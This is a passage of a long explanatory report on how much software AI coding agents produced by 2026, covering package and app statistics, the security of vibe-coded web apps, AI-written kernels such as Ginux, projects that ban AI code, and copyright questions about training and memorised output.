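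Malo and colleagues also tried to exclude packages that people publish once and abandon. They counted a PyPI project only if it had a second release within 90 days, and a Rust package only if it had more than one version. Growth still sped up after February 2025. This is mild evidence against widespread abandonment, though an agent can produce a second release almost as easily as a first. Spam and changes in the registries' rules may also have contributed to the growth.

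The number of new public repositories on GitHub rose by 67% in a year. A search in September 2026 found 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Many of the new repositories will contain homework, experiments or personal websites, so they aren't all programs that Holwerda could have overlooked.

In September 2026, a student who maintains an open-source app tried to find out how many of the apps on F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android software, were written by AI. In *How much of F-Droid is LLM generated?*, tintotint (2026) examined about a hundred apps, from Wikipedia and Nextcloud to small puzzle games and calorie trackers, and proposed three tiers based on how their repositories looked. The "Mostly AI" tier was for apps with significant signs of AI use, where tintotint expected a model to have written more than half the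 code.

tintotint admits to hating what language models have done to programming, while also calling them incredibly useful, and complains that human-written software has become hard to find on F-Droid. The criteria leave plenty of room for such feelings. Like Flathub's tag, they can also catch a handwritten app and miss an AI-generated one. tintotint concedes that there is no reliable way to detect AI-written code. An estimate for the whole store would also need a random sample of its apps.

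### From code to releases

Most of the extra code never becomes a finished program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

By their estimate, developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone changed about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. These developers made 2.8 times as many commits but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects. They published 1.3 times as many releases, a figure that excludes any effect of agents that work alone.

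Developers might adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on Docker, a popular non-AI tool that packages software to run on different computers. Developers' commits were still 23% higher some months after they adopted Docker. The lasting increase was 109% for AI agents that work alongside the developer, so timing is unlikely to explain most of that increase.

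The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to "weak links". People have to organise the code, review it and decide when it is ready, and a faster agent doesn't give them more time. In the researchers' model, each stage's output depends on the work arriving from the previous stage and the human effort available. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, and no change in human effort, multiplying incoming work by x multiplies output by (0.75/x³ + 0.25) to the power −1/3. Ten times as much incoming work raises output by only 59%, and even an unlimited amount would hardly raise it further.

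Agents do better than this formula predicts at the middle stages because they also do some later work, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take on more. For now, a programmer who sees 17 times as much code may struggle to believe that it has led to only 30% more releases, an increase that users may not notice.

### Use of the new apps

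TechSpot's headline also claims that no one is downloading the new iPhone apps. The article cites App Store downloads, which rose by 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first part of 2026. But those figures cover the whole store, including apps that have been popular for years. If new apps normally account for 2% of downloads, their downloads could double and the total would rise by only 2%.

Demirer and colleagues have better evidence, because they looked at new apps. They tracked the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store (which distributes browser extensions), and SourceForge, an older site for open-source programs. The number of new apps grew quickly in Apple's and Chrome's stores and more slowly in Google's, and barely changed on SourceForge. Using ratings or downloads to measure how much people used new apps in their first three months, the researchers found that total use had not risen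 in any of the four.

People may be using the same amount of software but now finding apps that suit them better. Demirer and colleagues found little support for this, since a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which.

Having no audience is also normal for software. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10.3 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star. A small audience doesn't make a program worthless. Sean's text editor for old Macintosh computers might satisfy all 50 people who want one and still look like a failure in these figures.

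### Applications on the web

Many AI-generated applications run on the web and don't need an app store. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found 74,800 GitHub repositories with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. After removing tutorials and projects that were very small, very large or barely documented, they had 38,078. They kept only projects in which AI accounted for the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, 8,695 of them for the web.

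Of the web applications, 984 (11.3%) had a working link to a live version. Their developers had at least put them online, but this percentage is a poor measure of how many of the applications are useful. A live site may have no visitors, and the figure excludes useful applications that run on a home server or are online at an address not listed in the repository.

The median project had just over eight days between its first and last commits. Censoring may have shortened this figure, as it did in the older GitHub studies, so projects may not have been abandoned as quickly as it suggests.

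Deng and colleagues audited 200 of the live applications, chosen at random. They had two coding agents search each one for security flaws, using two different sets of instructions. This produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Another agent tested whether the flaws left after removing duplicates were exploitable, and two of the researchers checked the ones that passed by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications (91%) and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical.

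The most common flaws let people access data or functions that should have been closed to them. A healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information. In another application, the sign-in code looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking a password. A comment in the code said to add the check later.

The study didn't compare these applications with similar handwritten ones, so the 91% doesn't establish that AI made them less secure. Alfman could still be right that ordinary commercial code is full of security flaws. But someone deciding whether to give one of these sites their medical records doesn't need a comparison with handwritten code. Because the 90% rule limited the study to projects in which people had written very little of the code, the results may not apply to an application whose developer rewrote a fifth of it. Asking for production-ready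 software and using agents with stronger security safeguards both reduced the number of flaws, but neither removed them all.

### Is the code becoming more alike?

Sneddon complained that many of the rejected Flathub applications resembled older ones. If many developers ask the same few models for code, their programs might well turn out alike.

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, looked for signs of this in 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python, all of which now show traces of coding agents. They compared each project's code from 2021, before ChatGPT, with its code from 2024 and 2026. One measure used AI models to represent each function (a small unit of code that does one job) as a list of numbers. Functions that do similar things get similar lists, even if their code looks different. The other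 compared the functions' wording and grammatical structure.

By both measures, the functions in the Java projects were less alike in 2024 and 2026 than in 2021. The Python projects showed no significant change. Quality was mostly stable. Relative to their size, the projects had fewer "code smells" (patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain) in the agent era. Complexity, reliability and security showed no consistent change.

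Marchezan and colleagues compared functions within each project, so their study doesn't address Sneddon's complaint. A thousand note-taking apps could be almost identical even if each contained varied code. The study is more relevant to the fear that agents will fill good projects with repetitive code. The researchers found no sign of that, whereas GitClear reported a sharp rise in duplication across a much larger collection. One possible reason is that maintainers of long-running projects refuse copied code. Much of the code in those projects may also predate the agents, which would hide a change in the newest parts.

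### Ambitious programs and useful repairs

In July 2026, Sneddon asked where the vibe-coded Photoshop clone was. Between 30 September and 7 October, the developers of the Craft suite created 12 open-source applications modelled on Photoshop, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and other major commercial programs. Malo and colleagues counted 11,760 commits over 12 days, at least 61% of which listed AI as a co-author. The suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code.

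Craft's developers describe nine of the applications as alpha (early test) versions and the other three as even less complete. They rate the median application as 50% ready for real work. Release files had more than four million downloads, but that includes automatic updates. The suite is impressive evidence of how quickly people can now produce a large program, but it can't yet replace Photoshop for designers working to a deadline.

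Less ambitious replacements are more common. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products and searched for open-source projects that did much the same job. They found up to 575, a third of which had started after February 2025. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, were that new. But few people may be switching. On Homebrew, a tool for installing Mac software, AppFlowy had 2.4% as many installations as Notion, the commercial product it imitates. Bruno, an open-source tool for software developers, had 54% as many as its commercial rival Postman, but Bruno is older than ChatGPT.

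Some of the best-documented successes are improvements to software people already use. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A computer can check these proofs, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote them. Experts have seldom done such work by hand because it is slow. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

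For a library used with RISC-V chips, Anthropic and its partner Theorem proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof doesn't rule out wrong answers or failures on larger inputs. But this is the sort of tedious work that Holwerda said AI's promoters had promised. Because it doesn't add apps to any store, anyone looking for a wave of new software would miss it.

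### Software that stays private

Public counts also miss most people who use autonomous coding agents. Demirer and colleagues checked GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that public activity identified only 24% of these users. Presumably most of the others used the agents only on private code. The marketplace figures also leave out companies' internal software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a business software company with several hundred engineers and a "2×" mandate for AI-assisted coding. Between 2024 and 2026, the company's private code grew from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000, and from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million. The average repository became smaller, which would fit a growing number of small internal tools. But the company might have grown without AI, and the amount of code doesn't show whether the software is better.

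Malo and colleagues set out the costs for a company to compare when it could either buy a program or build one. The cost of buying includes the subscription, setup and being tied to the seller. The cost of building includes writing the program, checking it, moving data to it and maintaining it, plus the expected cost of failures. Suppose a subscription and its setup cost $8,000 over three years. Writing a replacement by hand costs $15,000, and checking and maintaining it costs another $4,000, so the company should buy. If an agent cuts the cost of writing to $1,000, building costs $5,000 and becomes cheaper than buying. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance of a failure that costs $40,000, the expected cost of building rises to $9,000, and the company should still buy.

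Malo and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey from May and June 2026, in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Respondents didn't have to show that the replacement worked, and a skipped purchase might have been worth $50 or $5 million.

US national figures show no such shift. Between 2022 and 2025, packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6% of software investment, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same programmers built twice as many useful tools for the same salaries, the figure would not change. The private gain could be large, but neither the survey nor the investment figures measure it.

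### How shared software could decline

People who build private tools with AI still depend on public software, because their agents assemble much of each tool from open-source packages. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren and colleagues use an economic model to study what happens to those packages if users stop dealing with the people who make them.

In the model, a developer puts work into a package before knowing how good it will be, then shares it only if the rewards will justify the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Those rewards may be a better reputation, a job offer, consulting work or sales of a paid version. They come from people who deal with the project directly, for instance by reading its documentation or reporting bugs. Someone whose AI agent chooses the package may not know its name, so the developer gets less in return.

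Better AI makes packages easier to use and new software easier to write, which should encourage developers. But it also leads users to rely on agents, which reduces the rewards for sharing packages. If this second effect is stronger, developers share fewer packages and everyone has less to build on. New software then becomes harder to write, which discourages more developers.

The average user's benefit in the model is q × u × m^(1/σ), where q is the average quality of packages, u is how much use people can get out of a package of a given quality, m is the number of packages, and σ measures how easily one package can replace another. Suppose σ is 3, quality stays the same and AI raises u by 20%. Users are then about 5% better off if the number of packages falls by a third, but about 5% worse off if it falls by half. In the model, quality also falls, which reduces the benefit further.

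The predicted decline depends on developers being rewarded mainly when people use their software directly, and on users switching readily to AI agents as the agents improve. Koren and colleagues also consider a case in which only professional programmers use AI and everyone else continues to use software directly. Developers then keep their rewards while their costs fall, so they share more and better packages. Paying maintainers in some other way could also prevent the decline. Because AI lowers their costs, maintainers could accept less per user than they receive now, but only slightly less under plausible assumptions.

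Tailwind CSS, a set of tools for designing websites, fits the model well. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and its revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using it than ever. But Tailwind is one project, and its business relied on people visiting its website. Many hobbyists never expected to earn anything, and the developer of Astral would probably have worked on it even without readers. Attention can still matter to hobbyists, as it did to Zhang, the student whose operating system appeared on Hackaday.

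The rapid growth in new packages seems to be only weak evidence against the model. Koren and colleagues predict a long-run decline, and agents have made first releases so easy that the number of new packages is a poor guide to how many packages people will maintain. A better test would be whether developers of widely used packages start giving them up faster than others take them over.

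## AI-generated operating systems

Holwerda's refusal concerned operating systems, which hardly appear in the evidence on apps, packages and lines of code. An operating system is harder to get right than a note-taking app, but in 2026 coding agents produced several that boot, including at least one that runs an existing version of Linux's everyday software.

### What an operating system has to do

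When a computer turns on, its built-in firmware looks for an operating system and starts the kernel. The kernel then divides the memory among programs, decides which program uses the processor at each moment, stores files, and operates the disk, keyboard, screen and network card. Each kind of device needs a driver, code written for that hardware. Carney (2026) explains in *Creating a Useless Linux Userland* that a working computer also needs a "userland", the set of tools that tell the kernel what to do.

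The kernel can usually shut down an ordinary program that goes wrong, but nothing underneath the kernel can shut down a faulty kernel. If the kernel mistakenly gives a browser and a password manager the same piece of memory, a website might be able to read the passwords.

Carney began in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, "for my sanity". Recovering from a crash in QEMU takes a few seconds, and the devices it imitates are well documented and behave as they should. Real computers have faulty firmware, odd timing and devices that don't follow their own specifications, so a system that has run only in QEMU hasn't been tested under those conditions.

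*SeurOS* describes how a developer who writes as Seuros spent four months and $8,000, starting in late 2022, having language models write an operating system. After 20,000 commits it booted on his old ThinkPad laptop, so he tried it on a newer computer, whose firmware used a newer boot method. When he switched the firmware to the older method, the system printed a few lines and froze. The models had filled the drivers with addresses and timings that suited his ThinkPad's chips, and he couldn't explain any of them.

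### Examples of the surge

Two examples of the surge that Holwerda described on 1 July are vibix and topkernel's *Rux*. The project description for vibix reads, "Can we autonomously vibe code a kernel?" According to ecosyste.ms (2026), which indexes open-source projects, its maker created the repository on 12 April 2026. Five weeks later it had 56 open issues and three stars. *Rux* is a kernel meant to run Linux programs. The "AI Generation Statement" on its front page credits Claude Code and three AI models, and lists exploring the limits of AI-assisted kernel development as one of the project's aims.

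The SlopLabs collective is having AI write SlopOS, an operating system with a Rust kernel. The collective describes it as "built entirely by AI", from the code that starts the computer to the programs people use, and wants to see how far AI can take real software. SlopOS has only 17 stars on GitHub so far.

These makers openly say they used AI, which makes their systems easy for OSnews to refuse. Other makers may not disclose it, so the known examples are a poor guide to how many such systems exist. The three examples show that Holwerda was describing something real, but they are not enough to confirm a surge.

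### The r/osdev survey

Seuros comes closest to providing a count in *The Framebuffer People*. For two months he cloned every operating system that people posted to r/osdev, a Reddit forum for operating system developers, and ran the code through an analyser. He reports that only about five had a genuinely different architecture, and he calls the rest reskins of reskins of Linux. Almost none booted on real hardware, and none had the software needed for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, though some had beautiful websites and accepted donations.

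Seuros also talked to the makers and found that they usually could not explain what they were building. As a trap, he told one maker that the project lacked drivers for SCSI and PATA, two old ways of connecting disks. The maker instantly replied that they were planned, and Seuros concluded that the maker had no idea what SCSI and PATA were. In another repository, someone committed a change with the explanation "this computer has no BIOS", then reversed it two minutes later. Seuros took the change for an AI model's mistake that a person had approved without reading.

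His figures are less informative than they look. He gave no total, so the five could have come from 20 systems or 200. He didn't name the analyser or explain how he knew which systems would boot on real hardware, which is hard to know without testing them. He also didn't say how many of the systems were made mainly by AI.

Most importantly, he gave no figures for hobby systems from before AI. People who wrote kernels by hand also started in emulators. Many never moved beyond them, and few invented a new architecture. Linux began as an imitation of Unix and might have failed his test in 1991. If nine out of ten systems posted to r/osdev in 2019 also ran only in QEMU, his survey would describe a pattern that predates AI.

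The conversations are better evidence of a change. Someone who has spent weeks writing a memory manager by hand can normally explain how it works, even if it works badly. But Seuros chose which conversations to report, and he was looking for people to expose.

His forum post about the findings drew 115 upvotes and 137 comments. His own account, which is unsympathetic to the critics, describes five kinds of objection. Some people told him to stop gatekeeping their hobby, and he replied that he hadn't asked for any bans or new rules. Others dismissed him as an old man yelling at a cloud. Some found it creepy that he had cloned their repositories, although they had made them public. Some demanded to see his own operating system, and he pointed to small fixes he had contributed to Linux, FreeBSD and DragonFly BSD. The rest accused him of having an AI write the post.

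The last three objections are about Seuros and don't affect his findings. The complaint about gatekeeping is more substantial. He compares the makers to people who play Call of Duty and claim to have been to war, which implies that they aren't really doing the hobby. In his defense, he quotes a commenter who asked why anyone would outsource a hobby to an AI, and he adds that nobody outsources their guitar practice. The guitar analogy fits people who want to learn how kernels work, but not people like the members of SlopLabs, whose hobby is finding out what AI can do.

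Seuros was kinder about MOROS, whose author had worked on it for five years. The author bought cheap old computers to test drivers on, then more cards to make sure the drivers weren't tied to one model. MOROS runs on several generations of ThinkPads, and its author describes it as just a hobby. Seuros also didn't object to toy kernels that run only in QEMU, provided their makers admit it and have learned something. His sequel, *How to Build an OS Without Being a Degenerate*, published the same day, makes honest labelling its first rule.

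### From booting to running programs

Getting a kernel to boot in an emulator has become very quick. Suiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, which is narrated by an AI, describes an attempt to re-create the Windows kernel in Rust. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote about 5,100 lines, and after 38 minutes the result booted in QEMU and passed the kernel's own 14 tests. Along the way, the model corrected some subtle mistakes, including one that could have locked up the system when it switched between tasks.

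At that point the kernel had no way to load or run a separate program. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, spent eight more days on it and made about 1,290 edits. The kernel could then run a few small, unmodified Windows programs, such as the one that sorts lines of text. The Windows command prompt started and closed properly but couldn't carry out arbitrary commands. The part that booted accounted for 3% of the models' turns on the project.

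A kernel's own tests are also weak evidence that it works, because a model that gets a timer's behavior wrong in the kernel can repeat the error in the test. Suiche proposes using tools that try many possible orders of events, and mathematical proof for the most sensitive parts. He concludes that the kernel booted in 38 minutes but will take years to trust.

### Ginux

Gregory Kurtzer set a harder test by requiring his kernel to run software written by others for Linux. Kurtzer was a founder of CentOS and started its successor, Rocky Linux. Many companies use these versions of Linux on servers. On 27 October 2026 he announced Ginux, a kernel written mostly in Rust. Prakash (2026), in *Rocky Linux Creator Built a New "Not Linux" Kernel in 11 Days*, reports that OpenAI's Codex agent produced about 139,000 lines of code and tests in 11 days, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was no longer the newest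 model.

Ginux has its own memory management, scheduler, file systems and networking and does not use the Linux kernel's code. It accepts the same requests from programs as Linux does, so existing Linux programs can run on it unchanged. It can start Rocky Linux 10 to the point where users can log in and type commands. It also runs some programs from Alpine Linux, a much smaller system.

These tests are more convincing than a kernel's own because neither Kurtzer nor his agent could change Rocky Linux's requirements to suit Ginux. Rocky Linux also uses systemd, which starts and supervises most other programs and depends on many parts of the kernel working together. According to Prakash, running real software exposed bugs that artificial tests had missed.

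#### How Kurtzer divided the work

Kurtzer calls his method "human-directed agentic engineering". He decided on the architecture, the limits, the order of work and the tests that each stage had to pass. The agent wrote code, ran it in QEMU, diagnosed failures, revised the code and checked that older features still worked. Kurtzer then reviewed how the system behaved and accepted the result, changed the priorities or sent the work back to the agent.

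Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) reports that the founder of CentOS disliked some large pieces of the code but made himself leave them alone. He closed his code editor so that when Codex got something wrong, he could only give it new directions. It often responded by deleting the bad code. He said he kept it on course by using a lot of checkpoints.

Kurtzer's knowledge was essential to those checkpoints because he had to recognise faults that might not show in the output. For example, Linux usually starts a program by copying a running process, then replacing the contents of the copy with the new program. A kernel can get this wrong and still print output that looks right. Kurtzer warned that unguided vibe coding would not work for a project like this.

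He can't have checked all 139,000 lines by reading them, because at 500 lines an hour that would take 278 hours, and 11 days have only 264. He judged Ginux largely by its behaviour, which is a reasonable way to test whether Rocky Linux starts but a poor way to find a security hole that nobody has triggered yet.

Using the model cost about $8,000, the same amount that Seuros had spent on a system that worked on one laptop. Better models probably explain much of the difference in results. Kurtzer's tests may also explain much of it, because Seuros had mainly tested whether the ThinkPad's screen lit up.

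Huxiu compares Ginux with a C compiler that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 Claude agents write for about $20,000. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Carlini could check the compiler against existing test suites and other compilers, while Kurtzer had to work out for himself what would count as success.

#### What Ginux can't do yet

Ginux runs only in a virtual machine. It does not support graphics processors or NVMe, the usual connection for modern solid-state drives. The project describes its method of isolating programs from each other as stronger than the containers Linux servers use, but Ginux has had no independent security audit, so there is little reason to rely on that claim.

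Its compatibility with Linux is also uneven. Programs use "system calls" to request kernel services such as opening files and reserving memory. OpenNET's *Основатель CentOS и Rocky Linux представил Linux-совместимое ядро Ginux, написанное на Rust* (2026) reports that of 375 system calls in Linux 6.12, Ginux fully supports 82 (22%), partly supports 245 (65%) and blocks 48 (13%) for security reasons. Partial support was enough to start Rocky Linux, but another program could need an option that is missing.

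In Kurtzer's speed tests, Rocky Linux was ready for users after 12.9 seconds on Ginux and 42.6 seconds on the Linux kernel. But Ginux didn't have to load its kernel during the test, and its files were already in a cache. In fairer tests of processor, memory and thread performance, the two differed by between a few per cent and somewhat over ten per cent, with Ginux slightly behind on memory.

Ginux would fail Seuros's hardware test, but that test suits desktop systems better. Much server software runs in virtual machines, so a server kernel could be useful without ever working on a ThinkPad. OpenNET reports that the long-term plan for Ginux is to run isolated parts of AI infrastructure.

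Ginux was also not the first Linux-compatible kernel written in Rust. *Asterinas* (Koistinen, 2025) described another, whose developers were trying out a new internal design. In *Ginux*, his report on the experiment, Kurtzer makes a more modest claim for his own kernel: "the rapid integration of established systems mechanisms". He calls it a research prototype and does not present it as a replacement for Linux. He attributes Linux's advantages to its compatibility, security, hardware support, community and decades of maintenance. Ginux was less than six weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to tell whether he will maintain it.

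### Systems that refuse AI-written code

Other operating system developers have kept AI out. In March 2026 Redox, an independent system written in Rust that OSnews has long covered, banned AI-generated contributions. According to the policy as readers quoted it on Hacker News, Redox will immediately close anything "clearly labelled as LLM-generated", including bug reports and descriptions of proposed changes. One reader thought the word "clearly" weakened the rule and asked about submissions from people who hide their use of AI.

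Another reader predicted that maintainers would soon use AI while forbidding contributors to do so. That policy can be defended, though it seems hypocritical, because maintainers know how carefully they have directed and checked an agent but can't know whether a stranger has been as careful. By the same reasoning, Kurtzer could trust parts of Ginux that he would reject if somebody sent them to him.

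AerynOS, a Linux-based system still in early testing, adopted a ban on LLM use at about the same time. Linuxiac's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs* reports that the ban covers documentation and artwork as well as code, and that the project also had quality and legal concerns. Gloor (2026) keeps a list of systems with such bans, *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?*, and added Pop!_OS at the end of November.

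Two days after Kurtzer announced Ginux, OSnews featured AlpineBSD, which is built on the opposite principle. It is meant to let people use "as little AI-generated software as possible". The system combines the kernel of NetBSD, a long-established relative of Unix, with a userland modelled on Alpine Linux. Its developers allow no AI output in the base system or the main package collection. According to OpenNET's *AlpineBSD* (2026), they also ban AI tools from their own work and put packages with AI-generated content in a separate collection called "tainted".

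That separate collection reflects how hard it has become to avoid AI-written code. Users may have to either install a tainted application or do without it. They also have to accept NetBSD's hardware support, which AlpineBSD's developers describe as much patchier than Linux's. The developers, like Holwerda, can exclude only the AI-written code they know about.

### The product or the learning

OSnews covered AlpineBSD even though it was not an obvious candidate by the usual standards for a product. In *AlpineBSD combines NetBSD with Alpine’s apk package manager*, Holwerda (2026) warned readers that it had no installer and that they were basically on their own. Three weeks earlier, in *A minimal kernel in Swift, running in QEMU* (Holwerda, 2026), he had featured a kernel that prints one message and then waits forever. "At OSNews, we love us a hobby operating system project", he wrote. The kernel's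 developer wanted to have fun and understand how a program runs without an operating system.

If a hobby system's worth lay in the product, OSnews would find it hard to justify featuring that kernel and refusing Ginux, which can run much of an existing operating system. It would have to assess each AI-generated system on what it does. Many would fail, as would many written by hand.

OSnews's choices make more sense if a project's value lies in what its author learned. The Swift kernel is useless to everyone except its developer, who now understands something most programmers never need to know. Zinnia is more ambitious. Friedrich, in *zinnia*, says he started the project in 2024 to learn about systems programming, and it now boots on many real computers. Holwerda (2026), in *Zinnia*, was impressed that it could run the Xfce desktop on real hardware. Friedrich's learning led to a good product,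 but OSnews readers could have enjoyed the story of the project before then.

After giving up on SeurOS, Seuros spent two weeks writing a file system that kept every earlier version of a file, and this time he could explain every line. He then discovered that Matthew Dillon had released software based on the same idea in 2008. The file system added very little as a product, but Seuros considered it an education. He considered SeurOS a fraud, even though it did far more.

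This standard supports OSnews in refusing a system whose maker typed a few requests and read none of the code, but not in refusing everything an AI wrote. Seuros learned a good deal from SeurOS after he used up his allowance of AI requests and turned to reading the code. He found, for example, that some of it had come from Linux and the BSDs. A student could also learn by having an agent write a scheduler, then taking it apart and rewriting it until they understood it, but Holwerda's charge of theft makes no exception for this kind of use.

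Kurtzer is hard to judge by the learning standard. He already knew how operating systems work, and an agent wrote nearly everything. He mostly learned how to direct agents, and he published a 13-page report so that others could learn it too. People who love hobby systems for their craftsmanship may not care about that knowledge, but most makers of toy kernels pass on less. The makers of SlopOS and vibix are also investigating AI more than operating systems. OSnews could cover such experiments as AI news rather than as hobby systems.

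A concern with learning and craft would also explain why OSnews refuses AI-generated hobby systems but continues to cover Linux. OSnews's *openbsd and slopcode raindrop to a torrent* describes even the Linux kernel as "tainted" by AI, so the charge of theft would seem to apply to that code too. But people read about Linux because they use or depend on it, while they read about a hobby system largely because they admire its maker.

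Judging what somebody learned would take Holwerda more time than a blanket refusal. He could ask makers to explain one decision, such as how their kernel chooses the next program to run, and to describe what went wrong when they first tried it on a real computer. A chatbot could write a plausible answer to the first question, but an answer to the second would be harder to fake, at least if it came with a photograph of the frozen screen.

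## Is AI-generated code stolen code?

Holwerda's charge of theft combines four claims: that AI companies do wrong when they train models on code without permission, that the models reproduce that code, that the output breaks licence terms such as the duty to credit an author, and that people use AI rewrites to escape a licence.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model trained only on code its makers had permission to use could still reproduce a function without its author's name, and a program written by a model trained without anyone's permission might not resemble any of the training data.

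### Training on code without permission

A company has to copy works to train a model on them. US copyright law allows copying without permission if it is a "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

Two federal judges in California applied these tests to books in the same week of June 2025. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was highly transformative and fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Those claims have little bearing on open-source code, which developers put online for anyone to download.

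Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, largely because the authors suing the company offered too little evidence that its models would harm the market for their books. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors have since asked him to let them appeal, arguing that judges have already reached different conclusions.

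Code is more functional than a novel, and judges tend to allow more copying of functional works, which helps AI companies. But Chhabria's concern about the market could be a serious problem for them, because a coding agent can write a substitute for an existing program in days.

The most important appeal ruling so far concerned a search tool. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that puts short summaries called headnotes above court opinions. A startup, ROSS Intelligence, used the headnotes to train a rival search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for a very similar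 purpose.

According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge whose ruling it upheld, wrote in 2025 that ROSS "spits back relevant judicial opinions that have already been written", according to Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement*. A generative model, by contrast, writes something new, which a judge might find more transformative. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted that Bibas had expressly limited his ruling to non-generative AI.

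Lawyers disagree about how widely the reasoning will apply. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect a way of expressing an idea if there are hardly any other ways to express it. Bibas had rejected ROSS's merger defence because people can state a point of law in many ways. Merger is likely to matter more for code. If a network card works only when a driver writes three values to three addresses in a fixed order, every correct driver will contain those steps.

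Customers can use a coding agent to replace the same programs that AI companies trained it on. This resemblance to ROSS's tool should worry the companies. However, they sell the agent and not the replacements, so they don't compete with the original authors as directly as ROSS did with Westlaw.

The lawsuit closest to Holwerda's complaint concerns GitHub Copilot. Several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 after finding that Copilot could produce nearly verbatim copies of their code without the names and notices their licences required. Two rounds of dismissals and amendments left one claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and two for breach of contract, according to *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). None is an ordinary copyright infringement claim, so the case could end without a decision on whether training on code is fair use.

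The 1998 Act forbids people to remove "copyright management information", such as an author's name, from a work. On 16 September 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of the programmers' claim under this rule. Miller wrote that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The judges declined to consider a separate argument about what happens to the code when it goes into training, because the programmers had not preserved that argument for appeal.

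The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, celebrated the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), which described the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow law. But the ruling is also narrow, because the judges decided only that omitting an author's name is not the same as removing it. It doesn't give Copilot's users permission to copy. The contract claims also survive, since the trial judge refused to dismiss allegations that the companies had broken open-source licences (National Law Review, *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*).

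None of these rulings settles whether a company may train a generative model on open-source code. The fair-use rulings of June 2025 favour the companies, but both came from trial judges, and one of those judges expected many similar defendants to lose.

### How often models reproduce code

Whatever the courts decide about training, a program contains stolen code in the ordinary sense only if it contains somebody else's code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) measured how much code written by AI agents matches existing code. In each of 186 tasks, coding agents received a specification based on a public GitHub project and built the project from scratch. The score is the share of 12-token runs in the agent's code that also occur in the original code. A token is a small unit of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket.

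A file of 100 tokens contains 89 runs of 12 tokens, one starting at each of the first 89 tokens. If an agent copies the file but changes one token near the middle, 12 runs no longer match, and the score is 77 out of 89, or 87%. If it changes every twelfth token, the score is zero, although 92 of the 100 tokens are still identical. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a disguised copy, though a high score is good evidence of copying unless the code is very standard.

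Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, each scored above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks (13% to 16% of the total) and above 75% on 8 to 13 tasks. Eight other models didn't exceed 50% on any task. All the models worked from the same specifications, so the tasks alone can't explain so much overlap. The Claude models had probably memorised many of the originals.

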